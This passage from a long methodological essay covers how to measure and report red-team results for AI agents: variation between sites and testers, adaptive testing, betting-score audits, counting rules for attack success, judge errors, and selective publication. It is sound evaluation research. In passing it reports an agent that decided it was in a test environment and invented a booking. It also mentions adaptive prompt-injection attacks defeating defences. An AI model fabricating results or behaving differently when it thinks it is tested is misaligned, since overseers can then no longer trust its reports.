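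Suppose the testers return to the four sites, bring the total at each to 500 attempts, and find the same rates. The 1,800 extra attempts reduce the half-width of the confidence interval only from 29.5 points to 28.4. Spreading the original 200 attempts over 20 sites with the same underlying variation would have reduced it to about 10 points. The prediction interval would still reach 59%, because the sites' true rates differ no matter how many other sites are tested.

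Seah and colleagues saw diminishing returns of this kind in the hacking tests. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts per puzzle and then levelled off, so the second five added little. Repeats were still useful, because a single attempt can't show that an agent solves a puzzle only some of the time. On one set of 79 puzzles, one agent had both successes and failures on 45 puzzles, and the other had both on 39.

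The least certain number in the example is σ, the standard deviation of site rates. If site rates follow a bell curve, four sites narrow σ only to between 0.57 and 3.7 times the observed value. In the example, that range is 11 to 69 points, although rates between 0 and 100% cannot have a standard deviation above 50 points. With three sites, the upper multiple rises to 6.3. Narrowing the range to between 0.76 and 1.46 times the observed value takes about 20 sites.

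A single site can also change the results substantially. If the owner of the fourth site had declined the test, the estimate of σ from the other three would have been 6.8 points instead of 17.8, and the agent would have looked both safer and more consistent. If all the sites are clean, the estimate of σ is zero, which would imply that every future site will be clean too. Anyone with three clean write-ups therefore has to use other people's measurements to estimate how much sites differ.

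### Variation that researchers have measured

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea ran nearly the same test at two sites. For *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), they gave three AI agents 12 office tasks, such as processing a refund or scheduling a meeting. In each task the agent came across information it should not pass on, but nobody attacked the agent. The institutes used the same tasks, scoring criteria and AI scoring model, but each built its own testing software. Each ran every task ten times per agent.

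| Agent and task set | Runs fully correct and safe: Singapore | Korea | Runs fully safe: Singapore | Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Singapore's tasks | 17% | 15% | 52% | 57% |
| B, Singapore's tasks | 58% | 35% | 100% | 98% |
| C, Singapore's tasks | 23% | 27% | 55% | 47% |
| A, Korea's tasks | 21% | 20% | 46% | 40% |
| B, Korea's tasks | 36% | 32% | 60% | 53% |
| C, Korea's tasks | 19% | 18% | 37% | 38% |

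On the combined measure, the institutes' results were within 5 points of each other in five of the six comparisons and 23 points apart in the other. The large gap was for Agent B, and it arose because the institutes disagreed about how often the agent did the job correctly. Agent B handled the data safely in all 60 of Singapore's runs and in 59 of Korea's. On safety alone, the institutes' results never differed by more than 8 points.

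Results varied far more between tasks than between institutes. In Singapore's runs of a delayed-delivery task, agents A and C did everything the customer needed but broke at least one data rule every time, while agent B broke none. In Korea's runs, 17 of the 36 combinations of agent and task never produced a run that was both correct and safe. Ten runs of one task are therefore much closer to one trial than to ten. The small gaps between the institutes are also a poor guide to how much results differ between customers' sites, because two laboratories that agree on tasks and scoring have removed many of the differences between real deployments.

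Language made more difference in another part of the exercise that Seah and colleagues describe. Singapore's institute gave two agents 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. One agent behaved acceptably in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14% to 35%. These figures come from a single run in each language, and translation errors affected some of them.

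Canada's institute, which assessed the Farsi results, noticed that both agents resisted malicious instructions hidden in ordinary tasks better in Farsi than in English. It suspected that the agents were worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. Similarly, an agent that rarely leaks information on a particular site may do so rarely because it completes few tasks there.

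The largest of these studies, the preregistered *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), examines the software around a model. It tested six models on four sets of safety questions, covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and appropriate refusals. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work, for example by having it review its own answer. The study scored 60,112 responses.

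Overall, 75.9% of direct answers were safe. Two of the scaffolds lowered that by less than a percentage point. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has the model answer each separately and merges the answers. It lowered the figure by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). The splitting usually removed the multiple-choice options from the parts, so the model was no longer answering the same question. In a separate comparison on matched questions, Gringras found that replacing multiple choice with free answers raised the score for avoiding sycophancy from 33.7% to 53.3%. The two formats also used different scoring methods, so the gap combines the effects of format and scoring and may not reflect any difference in how the models behave.

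The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of question set. But a scaffold can have large effects on individual models that cancel out in the average, so a result from one configuration may not hold in another. On the same sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. The average change across the models tested was 0.4 points, which would badly mislead a customer using Opus.

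Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single overall safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect), with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. The interval is wide despite the sixty thousand responses, presumably because they came from only six models and four question sets.

None of these studies tested attacks on many real organisations. Government security assessments do, though mostly on conventional networks. CISA, for example, publishes summaries of its risk and vulnerability assessments that pool results from many organisations and show how often particular techniques worked. These summaries help defenders decide what to fix first, but they are less useful for predicting results at the next site. A pooled success rate of 20% could mean that attacks succeed about 20% of the time at every organisation, or that they always succeed at a fifth of organisations and never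 at the rest. Readers need results for each organisation, anonymised if necessary, to tell which is true.

### Site, tester, version and configuration

If the firm in the 12-site example sent a different tester to each client and one client's agent failed, nobody could tell whether the site was weak or the tester was skilled. The model version or settings might also have changed between visits. To separate these causes, the firm would have to vary one while holding the others constant. For example, two testers could attack the same site without conferring, and one of them could repeat the same attempts after a model update.

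Using a single tester everywhere makes sites easier to compare, but the average then depends on that person's skill. Suppose failure rates have a standard deviation of 15 points between sites and 10 points between testers. With one tester at all 12 sites, the standard error of the average is √(15²/12 + 10²/1), or 10.9 points. Doubling the number of sites reduces it only to 10.5. Splitting the original 12 sites among four testers reduces it to 6.6.

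Researchers have measured differences between testers less often than differences between configurations. In the auditing exercise, three of four teams found the model's hidden objective. This shows that competent teams can reach different conclusions about the same system, but four teams are too few to show how often. The comparison between Singapore and Korea changed both the tester and the testing software, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the 23-point gap for agent B.

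A model's version can change without the tester knowing. Gringras had to discard 2,000 responses that should have come from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, because the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them. A firm that records only the product's name could easily combine results from two models.

The effect of a setting can also depend on what the testers measure. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. In the exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, Korea's institute varied one agent's temperature from 0 to 1 and found no significant change in how safely the agent behaved. In the hacking tests, raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 cut another model's average score by 39%.

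### Carrying a result to another site

A clean result at one site doesn't limit how high the failure rate could be at another unless there is reason to think the two are alike. Kaur gives an extreme case in which all of a system's failures occur in situations that the test almost never includes but customers meet constantly. The test can then come out clean while the system fails nearly every customer. To see how closely tests resemble use, Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 messages from real chatbot users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the users' messages. This comparison covers only ordinary use, and the test prompts may be much closer to what attackers send.

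A prospective customer for the e-mail agent would first need to know what the agent could do at the tested sites. If it could read messages there but not send them, a clean result is no evidence about whether it would leak data by e-mail at a company that lets it send. The customer would also need to know what confidential data the agent could reach, which filters or human approvals restricted it, and which model version and settings were in use. Finally, the customer would need to know how many testers there were, how long they spent, and whether they worked on the live system or a copy.

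The customer should also ask whether the agent was doing its normal work during the test. In a flight-booking task that Baek and colleagues ran, one agent could not open the booking site, concluded that it was in a test environment and invented a reservation. Its handling of personal data in that run is poor evidence of how it would handle such data when making a real booking.

A customer needs less information to apply a reported failure to their own site than to apply a clean result. If the agent leaked a record because it could both read the files and send e-mail, any customer who grants those two permissions to the same version has reason to worry, even if the rest of their set-up is different. A customer relying on a clean result has to check every difference from the tested sites that might let an attack through, including ones that nobody there had reason to write down.

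## How adaptive testing, stopping rules and scoring change the numbers

The calculations so far assume that testers chose trials at random and decided in advance how many to run. Red-teamers seldom work that way. A tester who notices that the e-mail agent mishandles invoices will try more invoices, and will probably stop after demonstrating the problem. In most of this section, a trial is one request that the agent handles from a fresh start, so the trials are closer to independent than one expert's probes of a single site would be.

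### Why testers adapt, and what it costs

Real attackers adapt, so a test that uses only a fixed set of attacks can make a system look much safer than it is. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that attackers have repeatedly broken defences that looked robust on such tests. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that several of the AI agent defences that did best on fixed tests let through up to 50% of attacks when the attacker could respond to earlier results.

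The drawback of adaptive testing is that its results no longer estimate the average failure rate. Suppose invoices make up 5% of a customer's mail, and the agent mishandles 30% of invoices and 1% of everything else. Its overall failure rate is about 2.5%. If a tester uses 40 of 50 trials on invoices, the agent will fail about 24% of the trials, mostly because the tester chose to test so many invoices.

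Deciding when to stop based on the results so far can also bias the reported failure rate. A tester who stops at the first failure and reports one failure in however many trials it took will, on average, report a rate of 16% for an agent that fails 5% of the time. Stopping rules can also make a product look safer than it is. At a failure rate of 30% per site, a firm that runs three engagements has a one-in-three chance that all three are clean. That chance rises to 91% if the firm can run up to 12 and stops as soon as the latest three are clean.

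Significance tests have the same problem. Suppose an agent must pass 95% of trials, and its true pass rate is exactly 95%. The tester calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing at least this many failures from an agent that just meets the standard, and reports a problem if it is below 0.05. If the tester checks once, after 40 trials, the chance of a false alarm is 4.8%. If the tester checks after every trial up to the 40th, the chance is about 11%, and a tester who never stops checking is certain to get a false alarm eventually. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) points out that confidence intervals also lose their guarantees. Testers could avoid this by fixing the number of trials in advance and keeping to it, but they would then be unable to follow up what they find.

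### Testing by betting

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) works out what testers can conclude if they choose cases as they go and stop when they like. It defines a failure mode as a sizeable group of inputs on which the system's average score is below a required level. In the paper's experiments, "sizeable" meant at least 5% of all inputs.

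The audit tests two hypotheses side by side. The model's hypothesis is that no failure mode exists, and the auditor's hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will converge on one within a set budget of trials. Strong evidence against the model's hypothesis means that the system has a failure mode, while strong evidence against the auditor's hypothesis means that the system has passed this particular audit. The audit can also end without enough evidence for either conclusion.

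The auditor measures the evidence with a betting score that starts at 1. The auditor bets on a pass rate below the required one, and after each trial multiplies the score by the outcome's probability under the bet divided by its probability under the requirement (the likelihood ratio). Suppose the required rate is 95% and the auditor bets that invoices pass 70% of the time. A failure then multiplies the score by 0.30/0.05, or 6, and a pass multiplies it by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. If the first two trials fail, the score reaches 36. This exceeds 1/0.05 = 20, the threshold for a 5% risk of a false alarm, so the auditor can stop and report a failure mode.

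If invoices pass 95% of the time, the score's expected multiplier is 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 0.737 = 1, so the auditor's bet is fair and the score doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a score *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the auditor continues. Statisticians call these scores e-values. *CELEUS* (2026) uses them in ordinary model evaluation, where each human judgement is expensive and evaluators want to stop early.

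The auditor can also switch from invoices to calendar invitations halfway through. If the model's hypothesis is true, every sizeable group passes at least 95% of the time, so no choice of group makes the bet favourable.

This freedom makes the test less sensitive. With the same bet, the auditor needs failures to come sooner than an ordinary p-value would require:

| Failures so far | Latest trial at which the p-value is below 0.05 | Latest trial at which the betting score is above 20 |
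|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 16 | 10 |
| 4 | 28 | 17 |
| 5 | 40 | 24 |

With a bad bet, the auditor can also miss a real problem. If invoices pass 70% of the time, as the auditor guessed, the score crosses the threshold after an average of 9 to 15 trials. If they pass 90% of the time, they fail twice as often as the standard allows, yet the score tends to shrink because the passes lower it more than the occasional failures raise it. With this bet, the score tends to grow only if the failure rate is above about 15%. Zhou and colleagues therefore replace the fixed 70% with an estimate updated from earlier trials. They also divide the starting score among many possible starting points, so that trials spent searching for a weak spot do not ruin the score. This combination detected more failure modes than the other versions they tried with an adaptive auditor.

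The method lets the auditor pick any group, but the auditor must then draw cases from it at random, in the proportions in which they occur in use. Red-teamers will often break this condition by writing their own test cases. Zhou and colleagues accept that a failure found with written cases may belong to a group smaller than the chosen minimum, and they advise describing such an audit by how the auditor produced the cases. For the e-mail agent, a score of 36 from hand-written hostile messages would show that it fails on messages like those, but not how often customers will receive them.

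### How few trials an audit can take

Zhou and colleagues first tried the method on 448 difficult science questions, using a simulated system that was weak in chemistry. An auditor that already knew where the weakness was needed only 15 to 25 observations to establish it, which fits their headline result that an audit can sometimes reach a conclusion in about 20. Auditors that had to find the weakness themselves did worse.

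They also audited a real system that extracts details such as patients' housing and substance use from clinical notes. Its output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, above the 83% they required, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories of detail. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and so detected a problem that the average did not show.

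Neither experiment included human red-teamers or an opponent. The result of about 20 observations shows how quickly an auditor can confirm a well-founded suspicion about a large weakness, but red teams rarely start with such a suspicion.

### Why a pass takes longer than a failure

The auditor of the e-mail agent could report a failure mode after two trials, but could not declare a pass before using the whole budget. Zhou and colleagues prove that any test that limits wrongful passes to 5% has at most a 5% chance of granting a deserved pass before the budget runs out. This is because, until then, an auditor who is about to find a failure mode can have exactly the same record as one who never will.

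Only trials from the end of the budget onwards count towards a pass. If the required pass rate is 95%, the auditor needs at least 59 trials in a row without a failure, because a group just short of that standard would produce 58 in a row slightly more than 5% of the time. Zhou and colleagues used a budget of 40 in their main simulations, so the earliest possible pass under the 95% standard would be at trial 98.

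Anyone with a stake in the result has a reason to choose a small budget of attempts. Zhou and colleagues suggest using the number of attempts a typical user might make, with more for high-risk uses. An attacker is likely to be much more persistent, so the budget for security testing should be correspondingly larger.

Passing a weak auditor's tests proves little, however large the budget. In the simulations, auditors who followed a sampling plan fixed in advance frequently passed systems that had a weak group, because they were poor at finding it. Their conclusions were mathematically correct, since the systems had passed those audits, but a customer could easily have taken them as evidence of safety. Zhou and colleagues show that a pass certifies the whole system only if the auditor's strategy is sure to home in on any failure mode that exists, and then only as the budget grows without limit.

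No real red team meets that standard, but a positive control would show how far short a given team falls. In the simulations, better auditors needed more trials to pass a sound system because they kept directing tests towards its lowest-scoring groups, so a quick pass may be a sign of a poor audit.

### Failures that nobody has seen yet

A developer can often fix the failures that testers find, and may worry more about the kinds they miss. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) puts an upper bound on the probability that the next session will contain a kind of failure not yet observed. Naturalists face the same problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will be of a species new to them. The paper's method again relies on betting scores, so the developer can check the bound after every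 session and stop testing when it is low enough.

Li and colleagues tried this on recordings of real people using coding agents, sorting the failures into 538 kinds. The probability of meeting a new kind was about 15% at the start. Certifying with 95% confidence that it had fallen below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. That is about 150 times the 20 observations in Zhou and colleagues' headline result, because ruling out unsuspected problems is much harder than confirming a suspected one. Even then, the developer would know only that fewer than one session in ten should bring a new kind of failure. The bound also doesn't reflect how harmful that failure might be.

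Testers can still concentrate on the tasks that worry them if they know how much more often they chose each task than users would, and weight the results to compensate. If invoices made up half the tests but only 5% of use, each failure on an invoice would count as a tenth of a failure. A red-teamer who improvises doesn't have these figures and so can't use the bound.

### One try, any try, every try

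An attack success rate depends on how many tries are allowed at each goal and how many of them must succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise unequal comparisons, including one in which one method achieved 89% of its goals and another 31%. The first method was in effect credited with a goal if any of 392 tries succeeded, while the second had a single try at each goal. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%.

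Repeating requests can by itself produce high success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 supposedly harmful requests to an older Llama model, 50 times each, without an attack method. By their count, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The study that had compiled the requests reported 31% for a single try and 88% for the best of its 17 attack methods, with about 50 tries each. The settings and scoring differed, so the comparison is rough, but most of the 17 methods scored below 60% on that model. Some of the requests were also not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity clearly did so.

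Readers cannot convert a one-try rate into an any-try rate without knowing how success varies between goals. Suppose two systems each have a one-try rate of 10%:

| | One try | Any of 50 tries | All of 4 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal has a 10% chance on each try | 10% | 99.5% | 0.01% |
| A tenth of goals always succeed, the rest never | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red teaming as measurement, suggests reporting how the chance of success is distributed across goals, which requires a record of every try. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies often left their counting rule unclear, and that the figures could rarely be corrected afterwards without detailed logs.

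When success means the model did its job, requiring success on every try lowers the score. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They scored 100% if one success within a group was enough, but averaged 85.8% if they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Among all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict counts ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. *Humanity's First Exam* uses questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the gaps may be smaller on ordinary tasks.

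A defence has to hold on every attempt, so the chance that it fails at least once rises with the number of attempts. If an agent resists 98% of individual attempts, and the attempts are independent, it resists 50 in a row only 36% of the time. Its developer can report that it is 98% secure, while a vendor selling protective software can report a 64% attack success rate for the same agent. As with the two denominators for Claude 2, the right figure depends on whether an attacker can retry. If a control locks the attacker out after five attempts, the right figure is the chance that at least one of the five succeeds.

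### When the judge is wrong

All these rates also depend on the scorer, or judge. Let t be the true success rate, c the share of real successes that the judge catches, and w the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. The reported rate will on average be

c × t + w × (1 − t)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally safe systems look different. In their example, half of the attacks on each system truly succeed. For system A, the judge catches 76% of the real successes and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless responses, so the reported success rate is 46%. For system B, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. The judge classifies 80% of responses correctly for both systems, so publishing its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

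A judge's false positives matter most when real failures are rare. If attacks succeed 1% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, the reported rate is nearly 6%, and about 85% of the reported successes are false. Counting an attack as successful if any of its tries is flagged makes this worse. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, a system that never fails would have an any-of-392 rate of 98%.

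*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared 6,642 human labels for responses that four open models gave under attack with the verdicts of four automated judges. On a balanced selection of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than chance. Combining several judges did not solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed on the wrong answer. On one small model, the attack method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction for false flags. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

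These results do not mean that automated judges are wrong about half of everything they score, because the researchers sent people only the responses that another automated judge had already flagged. This left out the many obvious refusals that any judge would get right. The models were also small by current standards. But an attack success rate counts flagged responses, so errors among them have a large effect on it.

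Judges can also be too lenient. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), human experts checked 270 responses and found that the automated judge had missed 26 violations and raised 10 false alarms, so the reported attack success rates were probably too low.

If evaluators know c and w, they can reverse the formula and estimate the true rate as (reported rate − w) / (c − w). This gives 50% for both system A and system B. Both c and w have to come from human checks on the particular system being tested, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting them separately for each system and attack method. If a judge does no better than chance, c equals w, so the formula divides by zero and the reported rate can't be corrected.

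Human checks also let testers combine an imperfect judge with a valid stopping rule. In one version of Li and colleagues' method, an automated judge scores every session, people check a random share of them, and the calculation adjusts for the errors they find. On average, this cut the human labels needed to reach the 10% bound from 3,045 to 896, but raised the sessions needed from 3,045 to 8,943. The method is worthwhile if the extra sessions cost less than the expert time saved.

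## Which engagements are published, and what can be inferred from the rest

Even a careful engagement with accurate scoring can mislead customers if the firm published it because of how it turned out. The three write-ups in the 12-site example may be correct in every detail, but a prospective customer still needs to know why the firm tested those 12 clients and why it published those three engagements.

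### Choosing the sites before the test

The developer and the security firm choose the clients, scope, dates and testers before anyone knows the results, but these choices can still unintentionally bias the results. For example, the clients who agree to host a test may be the ones whose security staff have already locked the agent down.

Suppose 60% of the developer's customers have set up the agent strictly and 40% loosely, and that the testers would break it at 5% of the strict sites and 50% of the loose ones. The failure rate across all customers is then 23%. A firm that tested 12 customers at random would have a 4% chance of finding no failures. If it tested 12 strict customers, the chance would be 54%. It could then publish every result and still give other customers a false impression.

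The choice of scope, dates and testers can have the same effect. A developer may exclude the agent's ability to send e-mail because engineers are about to redesign it, or schedule testing for the week after a security update. It may ask for the testers it got on with last year, who may also be those who found the least. A firm that sells protective software could skew the results the other way by testing at clients that installed the agent in a hurry.

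Publishing all the results does not correct this kind of selection. The customer also needs to know which list the sites came from and how the firm chose among them. A random draw from the whole customer list would be best, but customers can refuse, and the bias returns if those with weak security refuse more often.

### Choosing the results after the test

The choice of what to publish can distort the record far more, because whoever makes it can look at the results first. To publish three clean write-ups, the firm needs only three clean engagements among the 12. If half of all engagements fail, independently of one another, the firm will have at least three clean ones 98% of the time. The chance is still 44% at a failure rate of 80%, and 11% at a failure rate of 90%.

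To see how far the three write-ups should change a customer's mind, compare an unsafe agent, which the testers would break at half of all sites, with an acceptable one, which they would break at a tenth. The likelihood ratio depends on how the results reached the reader:

| What happened | Probability if half of engagements fail | Probability if a tenth fail | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
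| The firm ran three engagements, and all were clean | 12.5% | 72.9% | 0.17 |
| The firm ran 12, and an outsider drew three at random, all clean | 12.5% | 72.9% | 0.17 |
| The firm ran 12 and picked three clean ones to publish | 98.1% | almost 100% | 0.98 |
| The firm ran 12 and published them all: 12 clean | 0.02% | 28.2% | 0.0009 |
| The firm ran 12 and published them all: nine clean, three failures | 5.4% | 8.5% | 0.63 |

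Three hand-picked clean results barely change the odds that the agent is unsafe. A complete record with three failures cuts those odds by more than a third, so it is stronger evidence that the agent is safe, although many customers would probably find the three clean results more reassuring.

A customer seldom knows which row of the table applies. If they think it equally likely that the firm ran only three engagements or that it ran 12 and chose which to publish, the ratio is 0.64. A firm that ran only three has a reason to prove it, because proof would lower the ratio to 0.17.

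The customer also needs to know how the firm decides what to publish. If the firm publishes every clean engagement and has published three out of 12, the other nine were not clean. If it always stops at three because its website has room for three, the customer can infer very little about the other nine.

### How bad the missing results could be

None of the three published engagements failed, but the other nine may all have been clean or all have failed. A customer who knows that there were 12 engagements, but not how the firm chose which to publish, can therefore conclude only that between 0 and 75% of the 12 failed.

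In general, if a share u of the results is unpublished and the published ones fail at a rate r, the overall failure rate lies between

(1 − u) × r and (1 − u) × r + u

The economist Charles Manski developed worst-case bounds of this kind for surveys and experiments with missing data. The distance between the bounds is always u, the unpublished share. Each additional result the firm publishes, good or bad, narrows the range by a twelfth.

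This range covers only the 12 sites. If they were a random sample of all customers, accounting for sampling error would raise the upper limit from 75% to 93%.

The bounds can change which product looks better. Suppose a competitor's agent also had 12 engagements, and its developer published ten, including one failure. Its failure rate across all 12 is between 8% and 25%. The two agents' ranges overlap, so either could be safer. A cautious customer would still prefer the competitor's agent because its worst case is 25% instead of 75%, even though the first agent has fewer published failures.

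Narrowing the range requires an assumption about the missing results. The most convenient one is that they resemble the published results, which here would put the failure rate at zero. Medical researchers have been able to check the same assumption about drug trials, because companies seeking US approval must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all their later-stage trials.

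*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the versions published in medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a way that Turner and colleagues thought conveyed a positive result, and three were reported as negative or questionable. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, whereas the FDA had judged 51% of all 74 positive. The drugs' average effect also looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's files.

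Worst-case bounds would still have misled a doctor who knew that there had been 74 trials and believed the 51 published reports. The doctor would have counted 48 positive reports and put the share of positive trials between 65% and 96%. The FDA's figure of 51% lies outside this range because 11 of the reports presented poor results as good. The bounds allow for missing results but not for misreported ones, so a firm that discloses how many engagements it ran must also score the published ones honestly.

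No standard correction would have worked either. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which reanalysed the same trials, shows that the share of trials left unpublished ranged from none for two drugs to 67% for another. Even for those two drugs, effects were 10% and 11% smaller in the FDA's data than in the journals.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs and found a smaller but persistent bias. The trials of one drug, vilazodone, closely parallel the 12-site example. Its maker had run seven trials. The FDA judged two positive and five negative, and the researchers found publications only for the positive ones. A doctor who knew that there were seven trials, but had seen only the two published results, would have put the positive share between 29% and 100%. The true share was 29%, the bottom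 of that range. Some patients in the five negative trials had taken doses that the FDA did not later approve, which may explain part of the difference in results.

The 2008 study could not determine whether companies had failed to submit the negative trials or journals had rejected them. In other fields, researchers' own decisions about what to write up clearly matter. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites a 2014 study by Franco and colleagues in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null ones, and 60 points more likely to be written up. A company that publishes red-team results on its own website doesn't need a journal's agreement, so it alone decides what to publish. Its customers also have no equivalent of the FDA's files to check the published results against.

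### Publishing the best of several scores

Companies can also test several versions of a product and choose which scores to publish. Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by showing users two anonymous answers to a prompt and asking which is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena allowed a few companies to test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten that Google tested in the same period. They found none from academic laboratories.

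Every score is partly luck, so the highest of several scores tends to be too high. If chance errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of two equally good versions scores on average 0.56σ above its true level. The gain is 1.5σ for the best of ten and 2.0σ for the best of 27. In a simulation, Singh, Nan and colleagues estimated a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions. Elsewhere in the paper they give a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and the two figures cannot both describe the same simulation.

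Their test on the real leaderboard is more convincing. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other developers' models ranked in between. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so chance easily explains the gap. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The researchers did not have the scores of Meta's private versions, so they could not measure how much Meta gained. They acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

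Part of the gain from picking the highest-scoring version can be real. If the versions differ in quality, that version is more likely to be a good one, and users benefit if the company releases it. The part of the gain that comes from luck disappears when someone tests the version again.

Selective disclosure can also distort attack success rates. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of the e-mail agent, each with a true attack success rate of 10%, and testers make 50 independent attempts on each. On average, the lowest measured rate will be 3% and the highest 19%. The developer could truthfully report only the lowest rate, and a vendor of protective software only the highest. A new test of either version would give 10% on average.

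Singh, Nan and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard publish every score permanently and limit how many private versions a company can test at once, for example to three. The permanent record would help more. If the developer of the e-mail agent tested only three versions, the lowest rate would still average 6.5%, but a reader who saw all three rates could tell that it was the lowest.

### When selection can help the reader

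Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018) found in *Strategic Sample Selection* that a reader who knows the size of a pool of results can sometimes learn more from a sample of the best ones than from a random sample of the same size.

Suppose a safety score has a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a company tests the same product ten times and publishes the best score. The published score is on average 15 points too high, but it varies less than a single score would, with a standard deviation of about 6 points. A reader who knows there were ten tests can subtract the 15 points and get a more precise estimate than one random test would give.

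The result depends on how common large errors are. If errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, the best of ten scores has a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 10 for a single result, so the reader learns less from it. If errors follow a Gumbel distribution, selection adds a constant to every score, which the reader can subtract without losing any information. When a single score is published and F is the probability that the error falls below a given value, a larger pool helps the reader if log(−log F) is a concave function of that value and hurts if it is convex.

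This finding gives the customer in the 12-site example little reassurance. It compares one selected score with one random score, and publishing all ten would be better than either, because their average has a standard deviation of only about 3 points. The reader must also know the size of the pool, and Di Tillio and colleagues show that uncertainty about it tends to make the reader worse off.

They also note that the condition for their result doesn't hold when outcomes have only two possible values. Most red-team write-ups report such outcomes. The three hand-picked clean results had a likelihood ratio of 0.98, compared with 0.17 for three random ones. Selection can still make pass-or-fail results more informative if clean ones are rare. Suppose testers would get a clean result at 10% of sites with an acceptable agent and at 1% with an unsafe one. One random engagement would nearly always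 fail and reveal little. But a firm that tested 12 sites would get at least one clean result 72% of the time with the acceptable agent and only 11% with the unsafe one.

*Strategic Sample Selection* also argues against forcing companies to publish everything. Testing costs money, and a company that cannot choose what to show may decide not to test. In one of the paper's examples, the researcher would run no tests if required to show both results, so the reader does better by letting the researcher run two tests and show the better one. A regulator could solve this problem by making the tests compulsory, but an ordinary customer could not.

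Companies do not necessarily gain from being free to choose which results they publish, either. If readers expect a company to show the best of ten tests, they will discount its score, and a company that ran only one test will look worse than it is. Every company then has to pay for extra tests to avoid this. In the Gumbel case, the extra tests gain a company nothing on average, so it would be better off if it could commit to publishing every result.

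All of this assumes that readers correct for selection. *Persuasion Bias in Science* tested a similar model in the laboratory, with some participants playing researchers and others evaluating their results. Those playing researchers selected their samples much as the theory predicted and always benefited from being able to manipulate them, but the evaluators departed from the theory significantly. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) had participants choose which verifiable evidence to show from a larger pool, and the results confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions. Although people evidently know how to select evidence, a company's customers may not know how to discount it.

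### What silence means

A customer who knows about the nine unpublished engagements might treat the firm's silence about them as evidence. In an article for VoxEU, an economics website, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin explain the reasoning with restaurant hygiene grades. Restaurants with an A display it. Customers assume a restaurant that displays no grade has a B or worse, so restaurants with a B display theirs to avoid being taken for a C. This continues until only the worst restaurants display nothing. Economists call this unravelling, and the best-known versions of the argument, both from 1981, are by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

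In the 12-site example, unravelling would lead a customer to assume that all nine unpublished engagements failed, because the firm would have published any clean ones. The firm would know this and publish every clean result.

The argument rests on several assumptions that often fail in red teaming. It assumes that companies cannot lie about their results, which is reasonable only if someone can check them. It assumes that publishing has few drawbacks, but a detailed write-up may expose a client or help an attacker. It also assumes that the company and its readers agree on which results are good news, but they may not if an alarming result makes a model look capable.

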